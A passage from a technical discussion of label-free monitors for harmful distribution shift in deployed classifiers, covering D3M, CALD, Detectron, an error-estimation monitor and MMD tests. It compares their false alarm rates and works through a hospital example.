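If the batch resembles the anchors, contradicting the predictions on it makes it harder to answer correctly on the anchors, so the inner product is negative and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the two goals hardly interfere and the anchor loss falls. Nguyen and colleagues found this difference in the expected direction on nine of ten datasets. They also proved that it must occur under a certain condition, but that condition held on none of the ten.

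### Disagreement without harm

All three monitors set their thresholds on unshifted batches, so α limits their false alarms only when P = Q. Any guarantee they give about harmless shifts depends on a link between disagreement and error.

Ginsberg and colleagues' theorem links disagreement only to a change in the inputs. In the D3M paper, Nguyen and colleagues also link it to lost accuracy. Let κ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between P and Q, and let ε be the model's error rate on reference data. They state that, if the labelling rule has not changed, disagreement and lost accuracy are equivalent once the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + ε). But the probability that the two models disagree cannot change by more than the total variation distance, which is at most κ, so no real shift can meet this condition.

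If the true labelling rule is among the alternative models and has not changed, every harmful shift permits more disagreement with the deployed model, because the true rule contradicts that model more often. But more disagreement does not imply that a shift is harmful. With two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, and it may be the deployed one. D3M's guarantee for harmless shifts covers an idealised version of the method and excludes this case by definition, since it counts a shift as harmless only if no acceptable alternative disagrees more with the deployed model on the new data than on the old.

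*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A perfect classifier separates two classes, and the data then move to a region where it is still always right. A second boundary can match the classifier's boundary through the original data but bend away from it in the new region. A monitor that finds this second boundary raises a false alarm.

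In the earlier example with two inputs, the deployed model correctly predicts the sign of x₁. Suppose the mean of x₂ moves from 0 to 5, and an alternative model gives the same answer as the deployed model when x₂ is below 3 and the opposite answer when x₂ is above 3. The alternative is right on 99.9% of the reference data but disagrees with the deployed model on 97.7% of the new data. The deployed model's accuracy is still 100%, so an alarm based on this disagreement would be false. A monitor could avoid the false alarm only by excluding such alternatives, for example by allowing only straight decision boundaries, but it would then miss the harmful case in which the labels do reverse when x₂ is above 3.

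CALD raised many such false alarms on real data. The table gives its alarm rates on the seven harmless shifts for each of the two tabular models it monitored.

| Harmless shift | CALD on TabPFN | CALD on TabICL |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes Readmission | 92% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | 8% | 13% |
| Credit Default | 100% | 24% |
| Folktables | 2% | 58% |
| Bank Marketing | 98% | 100% |
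| CelebA | 73% | 3% |

On average, CALD with TabPFN raised an alarm on 53% of harmless batches and 77% of harmful ones. It caught only 19% of the harmful batches from Camelyon17. With TabICL, which was used in the earlier comparison with MMD, the averages were 43% and 95%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the difference to TabICL's larger decoder, although TabPFN gave far fewer false alarms on Folktables.

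They trace the false alarms to the mismatch described earlier for MMD, since the anchor loss also responds to changes unrelated to the model's mistakes. In a simulation, they moved the data along the boundary between two classes, which is a harmless shift. CALD performed near chance for a move of 0.7 standard deviations but detected moves of 2.1 and 7.1. Its false alarms therefore also increase with the size of a harmless shift.

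### Estimating the errors instead

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. These predictions are often poor, so the researchers use them only to separate inputs with likely large errors, which they flag, from those with likely small errors. They use labelled reference data to choose the thresholds for "large" so that fewer than 20% of flagged inputs are flagged wrongly. After deployment, they track the share of inputs flagged.

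Suppose 12% of reference points have large errors. The second model correctly flags 8% of the reference points and wrongly flags another 2%. After deployment, it flags 20% of the new points. If wrongly flagged points still make up at most 2% of the data, at least 18% of the new points have large errors. The monitor subtracts an allowance for sampling error from this 18%, using bounds that hold at all times, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the reference share of 12% by more than the margin. A more powerful version, which Amoukou and colleagues use in their main experiments, compares the 18% with the 8% of reference points flagged correctly.

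The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that wrongly flagged points do not become more common. If the model predicts the extra flagged points in the example well, the alarm is false. In their experiments, they had the labels needed to check the assumption. It held about half the time, and when it failed, the increase was often below one percentage point.

They report the false discovery proportion, which is the share of alarms that are false. This share also depends on how many of the tested shifts are harmful. On four tabular datasets with artificial shifts, their monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the predicted errors, detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On census data from different states and years, their monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its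 alarms were false, so it avoided false alarms partly by missing about half of the harmful shifts.

They also compared their monitor with Detectron on a health survey. With the largest batches, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 74%, and 4% of its alarms were false. About 40% of the shifts were harmful, so Detectron must have raised an alarm on nearly every harmless shift, and their monitor on about 2% of them.

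However, Detectron also raised an alarm on 88% of batches of 1,000 points with no shift, whereas a correctly calibrated Detectron would do so on about 5%. The comparison therefore probably reflects a calibration fault as well as the weakness in the counterexample.

### What MMD still offers

The table compares what each monitor needs after deployment and what its stated error rate covers.

| Monitor | What it needs | False alarms that the error rate covers |
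|---|---|---|
| MMD test of the strict null | Reference and new inputs | Those when P = Q |
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Labels and the model's predictions | Any, for as long as the average risk stays within the margin |
| Zhang and colleagues | A few random labels, many inputs and a second model | The same |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Inputs and a model of the errors | Any, if wrongly flagged points do not become more common |
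| Detectron | Inputs, the training data and new training runs | Those when P = Q |
| D3M | Inputs and a Bayesian last layer | Those when P = Q |
| CALD | Inputs, labelled anchors and a decoder it can fine-tune | Those when P = Q |

An MMD test on the inputs needs neither labels nor access to the model. A hospital that buys predictions from a vendor may be unable to retrain the model or inspect its layers, but it can still compare this month's patients with last year's. One test can also serve several models that receive the same data.

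MMD can also detect a shift before any loss of performance is measurable. If a model predicts death within 14 days, new patients' outcomes take up to two weeks to arrive. With a death rate of 3%, 200 patients include only about six deaths, too few to tell whether the model has started to miss them. With the same 200 patients, MMD can detect a shift of half a standard deviation in a laboratory value almost every time, and it can do so on the day they are admitted. An alarm gives the hospital a reason to collect labels sooner, although it does not mean the model is failing.

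However, the hospital should not wait for an MMD alarm before collecting labels, because a pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged. Continuously collecting labels for a small random sample of cases would let a risk monitor detect the loss of performance.
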